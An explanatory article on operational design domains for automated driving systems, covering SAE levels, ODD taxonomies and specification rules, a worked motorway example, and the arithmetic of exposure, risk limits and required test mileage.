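# Operational design domains for automated driving: limiting where a system drives and assigning its tactical decisions

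## The driving task and the purpose of an operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design an automated driving system. An ODD might cover motorways with clear lane markings, in daylight and no more than light rain, at speeds up to 100 km/h. The developer does not claim that the system can drive safely outside those conditions. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research body of carmakers, first proposed the idea. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that industry and government now broadly accept it as a way to express what a vehicle's designers intended.

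### What an automated driving system does

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, published by the vehicle engineering standards body SAE International. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes an equivalent text. The sample in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software "collectively capable of performing the entire DDT on a sustained basis". The DDT, or dynamic driving task, is the work of driving a vehicle in traffic in real time. Automatic emergency braking does not meet the "sustained" requirement because it intervenes only momentarily and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

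Driving involves strategic, tactical and operational decisions, a division usually traced to the psychologist John Michon, whose 1985 paper SAE lists among its references. Strategic decisions concern the trip and the route, such as whether to take the motorway to an airport and which junction to leave at. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres, speed and margins, such as whether to overtake a slow lorry or stay behind it, and how large a gap to leave. Operational decisions are the small corrections of steering, brake and accelerator that hold the car in its lane from moment to moment.

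The dynamic driving task includes only tactical and operational decisions, so a passenger who types in an address is not driving. Tactical decisions are especially important because they determine how much operational ones can achieve. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second. If it follows a lorry with a one-second gap, even faultless braking may come too late, whereas with a three-second gap a mediocre response can be enough.

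### Who drives and who takes over

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles the design gives the human and the system. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can have both a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature, each with its own ODD.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road and step in without being asked. One aim of the latest edition of SAE's levels is to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). Strictly speaking, only a system at Level 3 or above is an ADS. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on. The person in the seat, whom SAE calls the fallback-ready user, may look away but must stay ready to take over on request. If the user fails to respond, the vehicle may just stop in its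 lane.

At Level 4 the system must manage the takeover itself. When it cannot or should not continue the trip, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping on the hard shoulder would usually be better than stopping in the middle lane. The line between Levels 3 and 4 was evidently unclear in earlier editions, since SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clearer language on it first among the changes.

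SAE's examples are a Level 3 feature for heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways and a Level 4 feature for a geofenced city centre. A Level 5 feature would have no ODD limit of this kind. The levels describe roles rather than conduct, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Legal liability is a separate matter. For an ODD, the practical difference between the levels is who responds when the vehicle leaves it. At Level 2 an attentive human should already be watching, at Level 3 a human needs some time to respond, and at Level 4 there may be nobody in the vehicle.

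### What the ODD is, and what it is not

SAE defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes this wording from the 2018 edition of J3016, and the 2021 edition kept it. A note adds that the conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current, although ISO has marked its counterpart for revision, according to iTeh Standards. Separate standards cover how to write down an ODD.

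Three other things are easily confused with an ODD. The first is the set of conditions that a vehicle actually meets. An ODD specifies the conditions in which a system is intended to operate, but the vehicle may meet others. For example, a car whose ODD ends at light rain can still be on the road when a cloudburst starts. NIST has proposed describing the actual operating environment in a separate structured document, an "operating envelope specification".

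A service area, the part of a city in which a company offers rides, is a narrower idea than an ODD. Standardland's *ODD*, which includes the definition from an ISO vocabulary, gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. The area is only one of these three limits, so a street inside it is outside the ODD at midnight. A company may also leave a district out of its service area for commercial reasons, even though its vehicles could drive there.

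A speed limit of 40 mph applies to everyone on the road, while the 25 mph limit in the example applies only to one vehicle, because its designers built it for that speed. At 35 mph, the vehicle would break no law but would be outside its ODD. Conversely, if another driver runs a red light, that driver breaks a rule, but the ADS is still inside its ODD and has to handle it, unless the ODD excludes such behaviour.

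### Why "safe in these conditions" is easier to argue

Before a developer puts an ADS on public roads, it needs an argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Engineers call this argument, together with its evidence, a safety case. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, take their definition from a British defence standard, under which the case must show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The environment is therefore part of the claim from the start. (Gyllenhammar and Rodrigues de Campos give Zenseact, a Swedish company that develops driving software, as an affiliation; Gyllenhammar and Törngren give KTH, the technical university in Stockholm.)

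A claim that an automated vehicle is safe everywhere must hold for all roads, weather and local driving habits, but the evidence for it always comes from particular places and conditions. Suppose a developer has measured, over one summer on Swedish motorways, how often animals run into the road and how quickly its cars can stop. Those figures are of little use on an icy mountain pass. Gyllenhammar and colleagues use the ODD to confine driving to conditions in which the models and assumptions behind the design are valid. In his doctoral thesis, *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar (2025) adds that a well-managed ODD can keep specification, testing and operation aligned, so that testers examine the same conditions that the vehicle later drives in.

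A developer who makes this narrower claim takes on extra duties. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer should show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human or through a minimal risk condition. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions, the developer may have to restrict them further.

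Let *a* be the rate of harm per hour inside the ODD, *b* the rate outside it, and *p* the share of driving time that the vehicle spends outside. The overall rate is then (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. A claim of safety everywhere requires a ceiling on *b*, often for conditions in which nobody has tested the system, whereas a claim of safety within an ODD requires a ceiling on *a* and evidence that *p* is tiny. If *b* were a hundred times *a*, and the vehicle spent one hour in 10,000 outside the ODD, the excursions would add only about 1 per cent to the total. A cautious assessor will still assume that *b* is large, but it has much less effect on the overall rate when *p* is this small.

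### Eight challenges, and how far an ODD helps

Older car safety methods concentrate on parts that fail, but an ADS can be dangerous even when every part works. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* points out that a function running on failure-free hardware, exactly to its specification, could still cause serious hazards if its designers have not managed the complexity and uncertainty of driving.

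Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren surveyed the methods for producing safety evidence in *The Road to Safe Automated Driving Systems*, a review that appeared in an IEEE journal in 2025. They judged each method against eight challenges. Their supplement to the review, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren's *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, lists the challenges and explains many of the judgements. A second document, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren's *Collection of research gaps*, has an entry wherever they found that a challenge is a fundamental one for a method, is an obstacle to it, or has an unclear effect on it. Together the two give this picture of the ODD:

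| Challenge | What makes it hard | Judgement on the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental uncertainty | Nobody knows in full which roads, weather and objects the vehicle will meet | Fundamental challenge |
| Interaction uncertainty | Other road users are hard to predict, and they react to the vehicle | Fundamental challenge |
| Responsibility for decisions | The ADS makes the driving decisions that a human used to make | Could help |
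| System complexity | Many functions and subsystems depend on one another | Could help |
| Self-adaptation | The ADS must adjust when part of it degrades, perhaps only for a time | No gap listed |
| Dependability requirements | Comparison with human drivers sets a high standard, so rare cases weigh heavily | Could help |
| Machine-learned components | Engineers struggle to validate a component whose inner workings they cannot read | Could help |
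| Frequent releases | Each software update calls for fresh safety evidence | No gap listed |

Responsibility for decisions is the least obvious of the eight. Gyllenhammar and colleagues include strategic decisions in it, which SAE leaves outside the dynamic driving task, but the difficulty comes mostly from tactical decisions, because they change which dangers the system meets. A tester might stage a car cutting in 15 metres ahead to see how the ADS responds. An ADS that keeps long gaps and slows early near junctions might never get into that situation on a real road, in which case the result has no bearing on its safety.

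An ODD that sets clear boundaries on where the ADS will operate could ease the first of the difficulties marked "could help", as well as those of complexity and dependability. An ADS that never leaves the motorway, for instance, does not need a function for zebra crossings, and its developer need not collect evidence on them. For machine-learned components, a concrete statement of what lies inside the domain might give engineers a formal basis for out-of-distribution detection, which means noticing when an input does not resemble the data on which they trained and validated the component. The words "could" and "might" come from the source. These claims are expert judgements drawn from a reading of the literature, and no one has measured the size of the benefit.

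There may still be problems where no gap is listed. Elsewhere in the supplement, Gyllenhammar and colleagues observe that changing the ODD also requires updating the minimal risk conditions, and that the slow, largely manual analysis this involves might delay frequent releases.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues' table of gaps has only two entries for the ODD, one for uncertainty about the environment and one for uncertainty about interactions, and both have the most serious rating, "fundamental challenge". The gap is in making the ODD complete and specifying it appropriately. A developer can exclude snow because it is a known hazard, but it is much harder to exclude a mattress that falls off a van, or to be sure that the list of such hazards is complete. Interactions are harder in one respect, because a rule about roads and weather affects other people only indirectly. A motorway keeps most pedestrians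 away, but it does not determine how a tired driver will merge, or how that driver will respond when the automated car brakes.

Five other methods in the table have the same rating as the ODD on both kinds of uncertainty: hazard analysis, arguments from the quality of the development process, formal contracts between components, scenario-based testing and formal verification. All of them depend heavily on what engineers can list or formalise before the vehicle drives. None of the methods that assess risk or adapt the vehicle while it is driving is rated a "fundamental challenge" for either kind, although several have other obstacles. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from having to write a limit in advance than from the idea of a limit itself.

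Designers draw up an ODD largely to reduce what they do not know about the road and the people on it, yet the review finds it weakest in those two areas. This may be because restrictions remove less uncertainty than they appear to, or because they remove a good deal but nobody can show how much is left. An assessor has to know which it is, because a tighter limit would barely help in the first case, while in the second it would make the vehicle safer without giving anyone the evidence to prove it.

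## Writing the limits as conditions that can be checked

An assessor cannot judge how much uncertainty a limit removes until the limit is precise enough to be true or false at a given place and moment. "Light traffic in good weather" fails this test, because two engineers standing at the same roadside could disagree about it. A developer can write a better limit in six steps:

1. Start from a use case, a description of the trip that the vehicle should make and of what it will meet on the way.
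2. List the operating conditions that the use case involves, such as road type, rain and the vehicle's own speed.
3. Set a threshold for each condition, with a unit.
4. State how to measure each condition, where, and over what period.
5. State which combinations are excluded, even if each condition in them would be acceptable alone.
6. Check that somebody could still use the service that remains.

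Developers usually go through the steps more than once. If the safety evidence is weak, they may have to tighten the conditions, as the University of York advises, and may then find at step 6 that too little of the service is left.

### From a use case to its operating conditions

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposed use cases as the starting point because the conditions in a use case belong to a trip that someone could really make. A person who works through the conditions one at a time might permit motorways but forget slip roads, which would leave the car no way to join the motorway.

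*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of the Swedish project that produced this framework, describes a use case for a lorry. A human drives the lorry out of a terminal and, once on the highway, asks the ADS to take over. The ADS watches for the end of the ODD, then negotiates to hand control back. If the human does not take over, the lorry brakes to a standstill in its lane. Even this short example involves the type of road, the weather, obstacles ahead and the time a person needs to take over.

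The framework sorts such conditions into internal and external ones. Internal conditions concern the ADS and its user. Some, such as a top speed, follow directly from the use case. Others need data, such as the takeover time, which developers can estimate from user profiles and usage statistics. External conditions concern the world around the vehicle, and developers generally have to model and estimate them. The distinction also affects how a vehicle stays inside its ODD, because software can limit the car's speed but cannot control rainfall.

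To map the use case to the ODD, the developer builds a quantified model of the external conditions on the intended trips and checks that the ODD covers all of them. If the use case and the ODD follow the same structure, the developer can compare them line by line. For example, if a second motorway route differed from the first only in its gradients, only the gradient line would need new evidence.

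Warg suggests that a developer can argue that the model is adequately complete if the data it is based on are representative. This condition is hard to meet because the rarest events are the most likely to be missing from a year of recordings.

### A common vocabulary

For step 2, a developer can start from a published list of conditions. Khastgir (2020), *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, better known as PAS 1883, sets out a hierarchical list for BSI. That list contributed to ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503, which is still in its first edition. According to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), the revised PAS 1883:2025 is guidance on applying the ISO standard, with more examples and without the content that ISO 34503 superseded. A developer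 starting now should therefore take the list from ISO 34503 and use the 2025 PAS as a companion, although the explanations in the 2020 text are still useful.

Both lists have the same three top-level categories:

| Category | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Things that do not move from their place | Road type, lanes, junctions, tunnels, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, other atmospheric conditions and connectivity | Rain, fog, light, mobile signal |
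| Dynamic elements | Things that move, including the vehicle itself | Traffic density, cyclists, the vehicle's own speed |

Some conditions are placed in surprising categories. Rain is an environmental condition, but Khastgir puts wet or icy roads under scenery. A parked car counts as traffic. Mobile signal matters most when a vehicle depends on a remote driver. Even so, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which uses ISO's categories, treats the connection as only one part of such a vehicle's ODD.

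Whoever writes an operational design domain can choose the level of detail, but under Khastgir's rules, anyone who names a high-level attribute has to comply with everything beneath it. Listing only "roundabouts" therefore includes mini, double and large roundabouts, with and without traffic signals.

Neither document sets test procedures or requirements for monitoring the conditions, which leaves much of step 4 to the developer. The ISO list also did not settle how best to describe an ODD. Five months after it was published, Kuhn, Thonhofer and colleagues (2024) wrote in *System and ODD descriptions and their consequences for Vehicle Safety* that no concise and practical description had yet become established.

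ISO 34503 includes rules for writing an ODD in statements that people can read. OpenODD, a standard from the automotive association ASAM, puts such statements into a form that software can process. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. The standard consists of a data model and instructions for expressing an ODD in YAML (a plain-text data format), spreadsheets or ASAM's existing language for test scenarios. Users can translate a definition between these formats.

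ASAM's concept paper, which preceded the standard, lists the tasks that engineers wanted to automate. A tester wants to check whether a given scenario lies inside the ODD, and a data scientist wants to see which scenarios enter or leave when the ODD changes. Both need a definition that puts every situation either inside or outside the ODD, and the paper requires this of the language. Software can then apply a threshold consistently, but it cannot check whether an engineer chose the right one.

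### Thresholds, units and measurements

A single number does not fully define a rain limit. Khastgir requires the limit to include the intensity in millimetres per hour and the period and area over which it is averaged. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a weather radar may report an average of 2 mm/h for a square kilometre while a much heavier burst is falling on the car.

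Words for rain are even less reliable. Khastgir suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst above that, but lets authors choose other bands. One of ASAM's syntax examples defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops over 1 mm across. Rain falling at 6 mm/h with drops that large is heavy by ASAM's example but moderate by Khastgir's bands.

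For fog, Khastgir recommends the meteorological optical range, the distance over which air reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5 per cent of its original strength. If that range is *V*, the share of light left after a distance *d* in uniform fog is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/*V*.

A developer can use a car's stopping distance to help set a minimum visibility. If a car travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², it covers 27.8 metres before braking and 27.8² / (2 × 5), or about 77 metres, while braking. Its stopping distance is therefore about 105 metres. The minimum visibility may need to exceed this distance, because with a visibility of 105 metres only 5 per cent of the light from an obstacle 105 metres away would reach the camera directly. With a visibility of 300 metres, about 35 per cent would. Tests would have to show whether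 the camera can detect a dark tyre on the road under those conditions.

Visibility is a measure of human sight, and Khastgir warns that it applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths. A developer who relies on radar in fog needs separate evidence for the radar.

Step 5 is necessary because conditions interact. One of Khastgir's examples is a vehicle with a top speed of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. A checklist with a "yes" beside motorways and another beside rain would not show that the top speed depends on the weather, but a written statement can. A vehicle may also be able to handle wind or rain alone but not both together.

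### The ODD as a set of situations

Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, sought to define these ideas mathematically in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. Shakeri objected that SAE's definition leaves terms such as "operating condition" unclear and does not relate the ODD to the wider world in which vehicles drive.

The formalisation starts from that wider world. Each attribute has a set of possible values, which Shakeri calls its data type. Road type, for instance, might be motorway, regional or rural. With *D*₁ to *D*ₙ as the data types of all the relevant attributes, the operational domain is every possible combination of values:

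OD = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₙ

An operational domain defined by three road types and two weather conditions, wet and dry, would have six elements, one for each combination. Adding a continuous quantity such as speed would make the number of elements infinite.

A statement compares one attribute with a value, as in "road type = motorway" or "speed < 60 km/h". An ODD specification joins statements with "and" and "not", and the ODD is the set of all elements of the operational domain for which the specification is true. The specification is a finite text, but the ODD it defines may be an infinite set. Quite different specifications can define the same ODD.

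At any moment the attributes around the vehicle have particular values, which together form one element of the operational domain. Shakeri calls this the current operational domain, or COD. To monitor the ODD is to evaluate the specification for that element:

COD ∈ ODD if and only if Spec(COD) = true

Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but "and" and "not" can already express a simple one. "If it is raining, drive no faster than 80 km/h" means the same as "not (raining and faster than 80 km/h)".

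Time and measurement error are harder to handle, and Shakeri does not resolve either. If rain exceeds the limit for two seconds and then eases, the car has, strictly speaking, left its ODD and returned. A developer would probably prefer to average over a minute, but then the car could drive through a short, intense burst without registering it. Measured values can also satisfy a specification when the real values do not. If a rain sensor may read 20 per cent too low and the limit is 2.5 mm/h, the vehicle should treat any reading above 2.0 mm/h as a breach.

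### Conditions that nobody listed

Every specification leaves some conditions unmentioned, so it needs a rule for whether those conditions are included. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025), which adapts a configuration language to the task, distinguishes permissive ODDs, which include everything not explicitly excluded, from restrictive ODDs, which include only what is named. ASAM's concept paper gives the example of a blank ODD, which includes every condition in the underlying list in permissive mode and none of them in restrictive mode.

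Khastgir mentions hail only in a note, as something that ODD authors may wish to take into account. If an author forgets it, a permissive rule allows the car to drive through a hailstorm, and the developer has claimed by omission that it can do so safely. Under a restrictive rule, hail is outside the ODD, and the car should hand over or stop. The developer may discover the permissive mistake only through a crash, whereas a customer will complain about the restrictive one when the car refuses to drive, which is a much better way to find out.

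Shakeri nevertheless describes the permissive assumption as a basic one, and gives two reasons why a specification might not mention smoke. The vehicle may have no means of measuring smoke, or its sensors may work perfectly well in it. The permissive assumption allows driving in both cases, though they are nearly opposite. ASAM's paper points out a similar problem with lane width. If the specification does not mention lane width, a permissive ODD would include lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for most cars.

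The Pkl paper adopts the restrictive form, but a fully restrictive list can become very long. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, suggests a compromise. Any attribute that the ODD's author does not mention is excluded, but mentioning one includes everything beneath it until the author narrows it. "Tractors" would include all tractors, and the author could then restrict the entry to green tractors under 200 kW. This seems a sensible default for a safety case, provided that reviewers check the broad entries closely, because each one allows anything the author has not excluded.

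Neither rule deals well with a condition missing from the taxonomy itself, such as a mattress that has fallen off a van when the list has no attribute for lost loads. If road type, rain and speed all have permitted values, the specification is satisfied and the car is inside its ODD under either rule. Reading a restrictive ODD as excluding everything the taxonomy doesn't name would not solve this, because every real road contains something unnamed, so the car could never drive, and no sensor can look for "anything unlisted".

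ASAM's paper acknowledges this limitation. An author can make an ODD complete relative to a list of attributes, but the list can never be exhaustive. A restrictive rule therefore protects against an author overlooking an entry in the list, but not against gaps in the list, so the developer still has to show that the car can cope with the mattress.

### A motorway feature, line by line

The following specification is for an invented feature that drives a car along the motorway part of a commute. The last three columns show what can check each limit.

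| Condition | Limit | Map | Forecast | On-board sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Named motorways and their slip roads, where the law bars pedestrians and cyclists | Yes | No | Partly, from road signs |
| Road layout | Barrier or central reservation between opposing traffic, except on one-way slip roads | Yes | No | Partly, where it is visible |
| Own speed | At most 100 km/h | No | No | Yes |
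| Rain | At most 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute at the car | No | Early warning only | Yes, if calibrated |
| Visibility | Optical range of at least 300 m | No | Early warning only | Yes, as an estimate |
| Light | Sun above the horizon | No | Yes, from date, time and position | Partly |
| Roadworks | No cones, temporary markings or workers on the carriageway or hard shoulder | Planned works only | No | Yes, at short range |
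| Combination | No speed above 80 km/h when rain exceeds 1 mm/h | No | Early warning only | Yes |

A default rule completes the specification by requiring every other attribute in the ISO list to have an ordinary value, such as no ice, no hail or no smoke. An annex would set out these values.

No single source of information is enough to check every condition. A map is the best source for whether a road is a motorway, but it may be out of date, and it will not show a lane that a contractor closed an hour ago. A driver can use a forecast to avoid setting off into fog, but it cannot establish the visibility at a particular bend. On-board sensors measure the conditions on the road itself, but often late. At 100 km/h, a car that first recognises cones at 150 metres reaches them in just over five seconds.

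The choice of measure can also change the ODD by accident. Khastgir describes daytime as ambient light above 2,000 lux. If the table used that figure instead of the sun's position, the car would leave its ODD in every unlit tunnel and perhaps on some dark winter afternoons.

For step 6, the developer compares the ODD with what ISO calls the target operational domain, the conditions where the vehicle will operate. Suppose a commuter makes 450 trips a year, of which 150 fall partly in darkness, 70 meet roadworks, 30 meet too much rain and 10 meet fog. If these problems never overlapped, they would affect 260 trips and leave 190. Some will overlap, since foggy December mornings are often dark too, so 190 is the minimum. Here the developer would gain most from collecting evidence on night driving, and very little from a better fog sensor.

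The other 260 trips still matter for safety. Where the target operational domain extends beyond the ODD, ISO expects measures to mitigate the risk from the conditions outside the ODD. A motorway feature will nearly always need these measures, because its developer cannot control conditions such as heavy rain.

### Faults that look like limits

"Good weather" has no unit, and it combines several conditions that can vary independently. Most people would call a bright morning after a freezing night good weather, but there may be ice on a bridge. The operational design domain needs separate limits on rain, wind, visibility and the road surface instead.

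Numerical limits can also be wrong, even in a standard. In one of Khastgir's sample texts, the permitted "radius of curvature" on bends is less than 1/500 m. Read literally, this permits only bends with a radius of less than two millimetres. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of less than 1/500 per metre, which means a radius of more than 500 metres. A check for plausible values would catch this mistake, but a unit check would not, because two millimetres is a valid length.

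Limits can also disappear when someone copies them from one format to another. Khastgir includes two versions of an ODD for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text version permits both without mentioning depth. Automatic translation between formats, which OpenODD is meant to support, should make such losses less likely.

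The condition "no pedestrians" is a more dangerous fault because it sounds precise. Shakeri's worked example describes a system for motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", which is a legal rule about a type of road. The formal version instead states that no pedestrian is present, which is a physical condition at a particular moment. The prohibition can still be in force when a driver whose car has broken down walks along the hard shoulder.

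Under the legal reading, the car is still inside its ODD when it meets that driver, and its developer must show that it responds safely. Under the physical reading, the car leaves its ODD as soon as the driver steps onto the road, just when a safe response matters most. A developer could then report excellent results "within the ODD" only because every encounter with a pedestrian fell outside it. The invented feature therefore limits the type of road, which can be checked against a map, and the car must still be able to handle the stranded driver.

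## Estimating how much uncertainty a restriction removes

An assessor can use a precise limit to determine which situations lie outside the ODD, but not how much safer the vehicle becomes by avoiding them. A restriction can reduce the kinds of situation engineers have to analyse, make the vehicle encounter dangerous situations less often, and make test data more representative of the conditions of use. These effects can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so developers have to demonstrate each one separately.

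### Counting the situations that remain

Suppose a developer describes the road, weather and traffic with ten conditions, each with four possible values, such as absent, light, moderate or heavy for rain. This gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. If the developer restricts the system to one value for each of six conditions, including road type, lighting and rain, only the other four can vary. That leaves 4⁴ = 256 combinations, fewer by a factor of 4,096.

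A team of engineers can review 256 combinations by hand. Spread evenly, 10,000 hours of recordings would provide 39 hours for each combination, compared with 34 seconds for each of the original million.

The risk does not fall by the same factor, because some combinations are much more common or more dangerous than others. If combination *i* takes up a share *p*ᵢ of driving time and causes harm at a rate of *h*ᵢ per hour, the overall rate is

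*R* = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Fixing six conditions removes most of the terms and scales up the remaining shares so that they again add up to one. Suppose the 256 remaining combinations made up 60 per cent of driving time before the restriction, with an average harm rate of *a*, and the rate in the others was five times as high. The overall rate falls from 0.6*a* + 0.4 × 5*a* = 2.6*a* to *a*, so the risk per hour falls by a factor of 2.6. A different restriction could raise the risk per hour, for example if the developer excluded slow town traffic and kept fast rural roads.

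The count also treats each combination as a single situation. A dry motorway in daylight with moderate traffic may be one combination out of 256, but it includes cars that merge smoothly, cars that merge and then brake, and cars that lose a roof box. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reviewed 86 papers on how to find dangerous scenarios. Zhang, Tao and colleagues called limiting the ODD the most common way to bound what a highly automated vehicle may meet, but they described the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite and saw this as a problem for covering any given ODD.

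### How often the vehicle meets a danger

Exposure is how often a vehicle meets a given situation, for example per hour of driving. The harm from a situation is its exposure multiplied by the average harm per encounter, so a restriction that makes encounters ten times rarer cuts the harm tenfold if each encounter is no more dangerous than before.

That assumption can fail. Suppose a car meets pedestrians 1,000 times less often on motorways than in town, but each encounter is 50 times as likely to end in a death, because the car is travelling faster and its developers had few such encounters to train it on. The risk of a pedestrian death falls 20-fold, and an estimate based only on exposure would overstate that reduction by a factor of 50.

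Developers also have to measure exposure under the right conditions. Exposure depends partly on how the vehicle drives, so they cannot determine it from maps and weather records alone. Lower exposure for the ADS does not always mean lower exposure for its passengers. If the ADS hands over control when heavy rain begins, the rain no longer counts towards its exposure, but someone still has to drive through it.

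### Matching the tests to the road

A system's measured failure rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with software that correctly recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and a tester who reverses the numbers measures 86 per cent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, a mix neither tester used, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent.

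The same thing happens if a vehicle detects obstacles better on dry roads than on wet ones. If the ODD allows only dry roads, the developer no longer needs to know how common wet roads are. With six of the ten conditions fixed, only the other four have to appear in the right proportions. In road tests, the vehicle must encounter the relevant scenarios and conditions as often as it would in service, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

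Some efficient test methods do not account for how often situations occur. In combinatorial testing, for example, engineers might choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values, such as fog and a curved road, appears at least once. This is a good way to find faults, but Wiesbrock argues that the results cannot support a claim about accuracy in use unless the tester also knows how common the situations are.

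In importance sampling, a tester includes dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then weights the results to correct for this. If fog is 20 times as common in the test as on the road, each result in fog gets one-twentieth of its normal weight. This method, too, requires knowing how common fog is on the road, and choosing the test mix becomes hard when many conditions interact. Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that applied importance sampling to test driving on real roads.

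To supply the missing frequencies, Wiesbrock adds probabilities to a structured description of the ODD. Engineers state how common each value is and describe dependencies as functions, for example that temperatures are usually higher in summer. Algorithms then calculate a full set of probabilities, from which a tester can draw representative cases. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, whose surroundings are far more orderly than a road. Engineers also need a source for the original frequencies, which can change. For example, a new warehouse beside a junction could alter the share of lorries within a month.

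### Why a narrower domain does not shorten the test drive

The most direct evidence of safety is a long period of driving without a fatal accident. Suppose the tolerated rate is one fatal accident in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If such accidents occur independently and at a constant rate *r*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). At 95 per cent confidence, a system at or above the tolerated rate must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, so

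*T* = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 300 million hours

Betschinske and colleagues explain that this is the formula in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken. At 100 km/h, 300 million hours amount to 30 billion kilometres, and 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years to cover that distance. The system fails the test if one fatal accident occurs. The developer cannot then keep driving until the average improves, because that would give an unsafe system further chances to pass. A plan that allowed one accident from the outset would need about 474 million hours.

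The calculation uses only the tolerated rate and the confidence level, so limiting the car to motorways in daylight does not change the result. The test may take more calendar time, because the cars can collect hours only by day. However, the car is more likely to pass if the restriction makes it safer. A car that only just meets the limit has a 5 per cent chance of finishing the test without a fatal accident, while a car ten times safer has a 74 per cent chance.

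The choice of 10⁻⁸ therefore matters a great deal. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, derived several risk limits for automated driving on German motorways. For the vehicle's users, they added a small allowance for new technology to the present risk of motorway driving and arrived at 2.15 fatal accidents per billion kilometres. At their assumed average speed of 100 km/h, this is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would require 14 million hours of driving.

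Junietz and colleagues proposed that the limit for people outside the vehicle, who gain little from it, should tighten as automated vehicles become more common. Their formula gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour when automated vehicles make up a little over 60 per cent of the fleet. A target of 10⁻⁸ per hour therefore suits a mature technology better than a first launch, and it is about 20 times stricter than their limit for users.

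Changing the domain can raise or lower the tolerated rate. Junietz and colleagues describe controlled-access motorways as among the safest roads for car travel per kilometre. If the automated car has to match human drivers on the same roads, a developer who moves from city streets to motorways may therefore face a stricter limit and a longer test. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments* derives separate requirements for cities.

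The developer could also accept a lower confidence level, since ISO 21448 does not prescribe one. At 63 per cent confidence, 100 million hours would be enough. Betschinske and colleagues warn that others may see such a reduction as negligence if the developer cannot justify it.

A better option is to estimate separately how often the triggering event occurs and how likely the system is to fail when it does, then multiply the two to get the failure rate. For example, if 30,000 hours of motorway recordings contain no pedestrians, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the car meets fewer than one per 10,000 hours. If the car then handles 30,000 representative pedestrian encounters in tests without a failure, its probability of failing in an encounter is below one in 10,000, also with 95 per cent confidence. The failure rate is then below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Each estimate allows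 a 5 per cent chance of error, so the combined confidence is at least 90 per cent.

In this calculation, a restriction does reduce the testing needed. If the developer can show that it makes pedestrians half as common, the car needs only half as many test encounters. But the calculation covers only one hazard. The developer has to repeat it for every other hazard and keep the total within the limit, and hazards that nobody has listed go untested. The 300 million hours of ordinary driving would at least give unlisted hazards a chance to appear.

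The test encounters must also resemble real ones, which is hard to prove. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving, mainly using automatic emergency braking as their example. They judged that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

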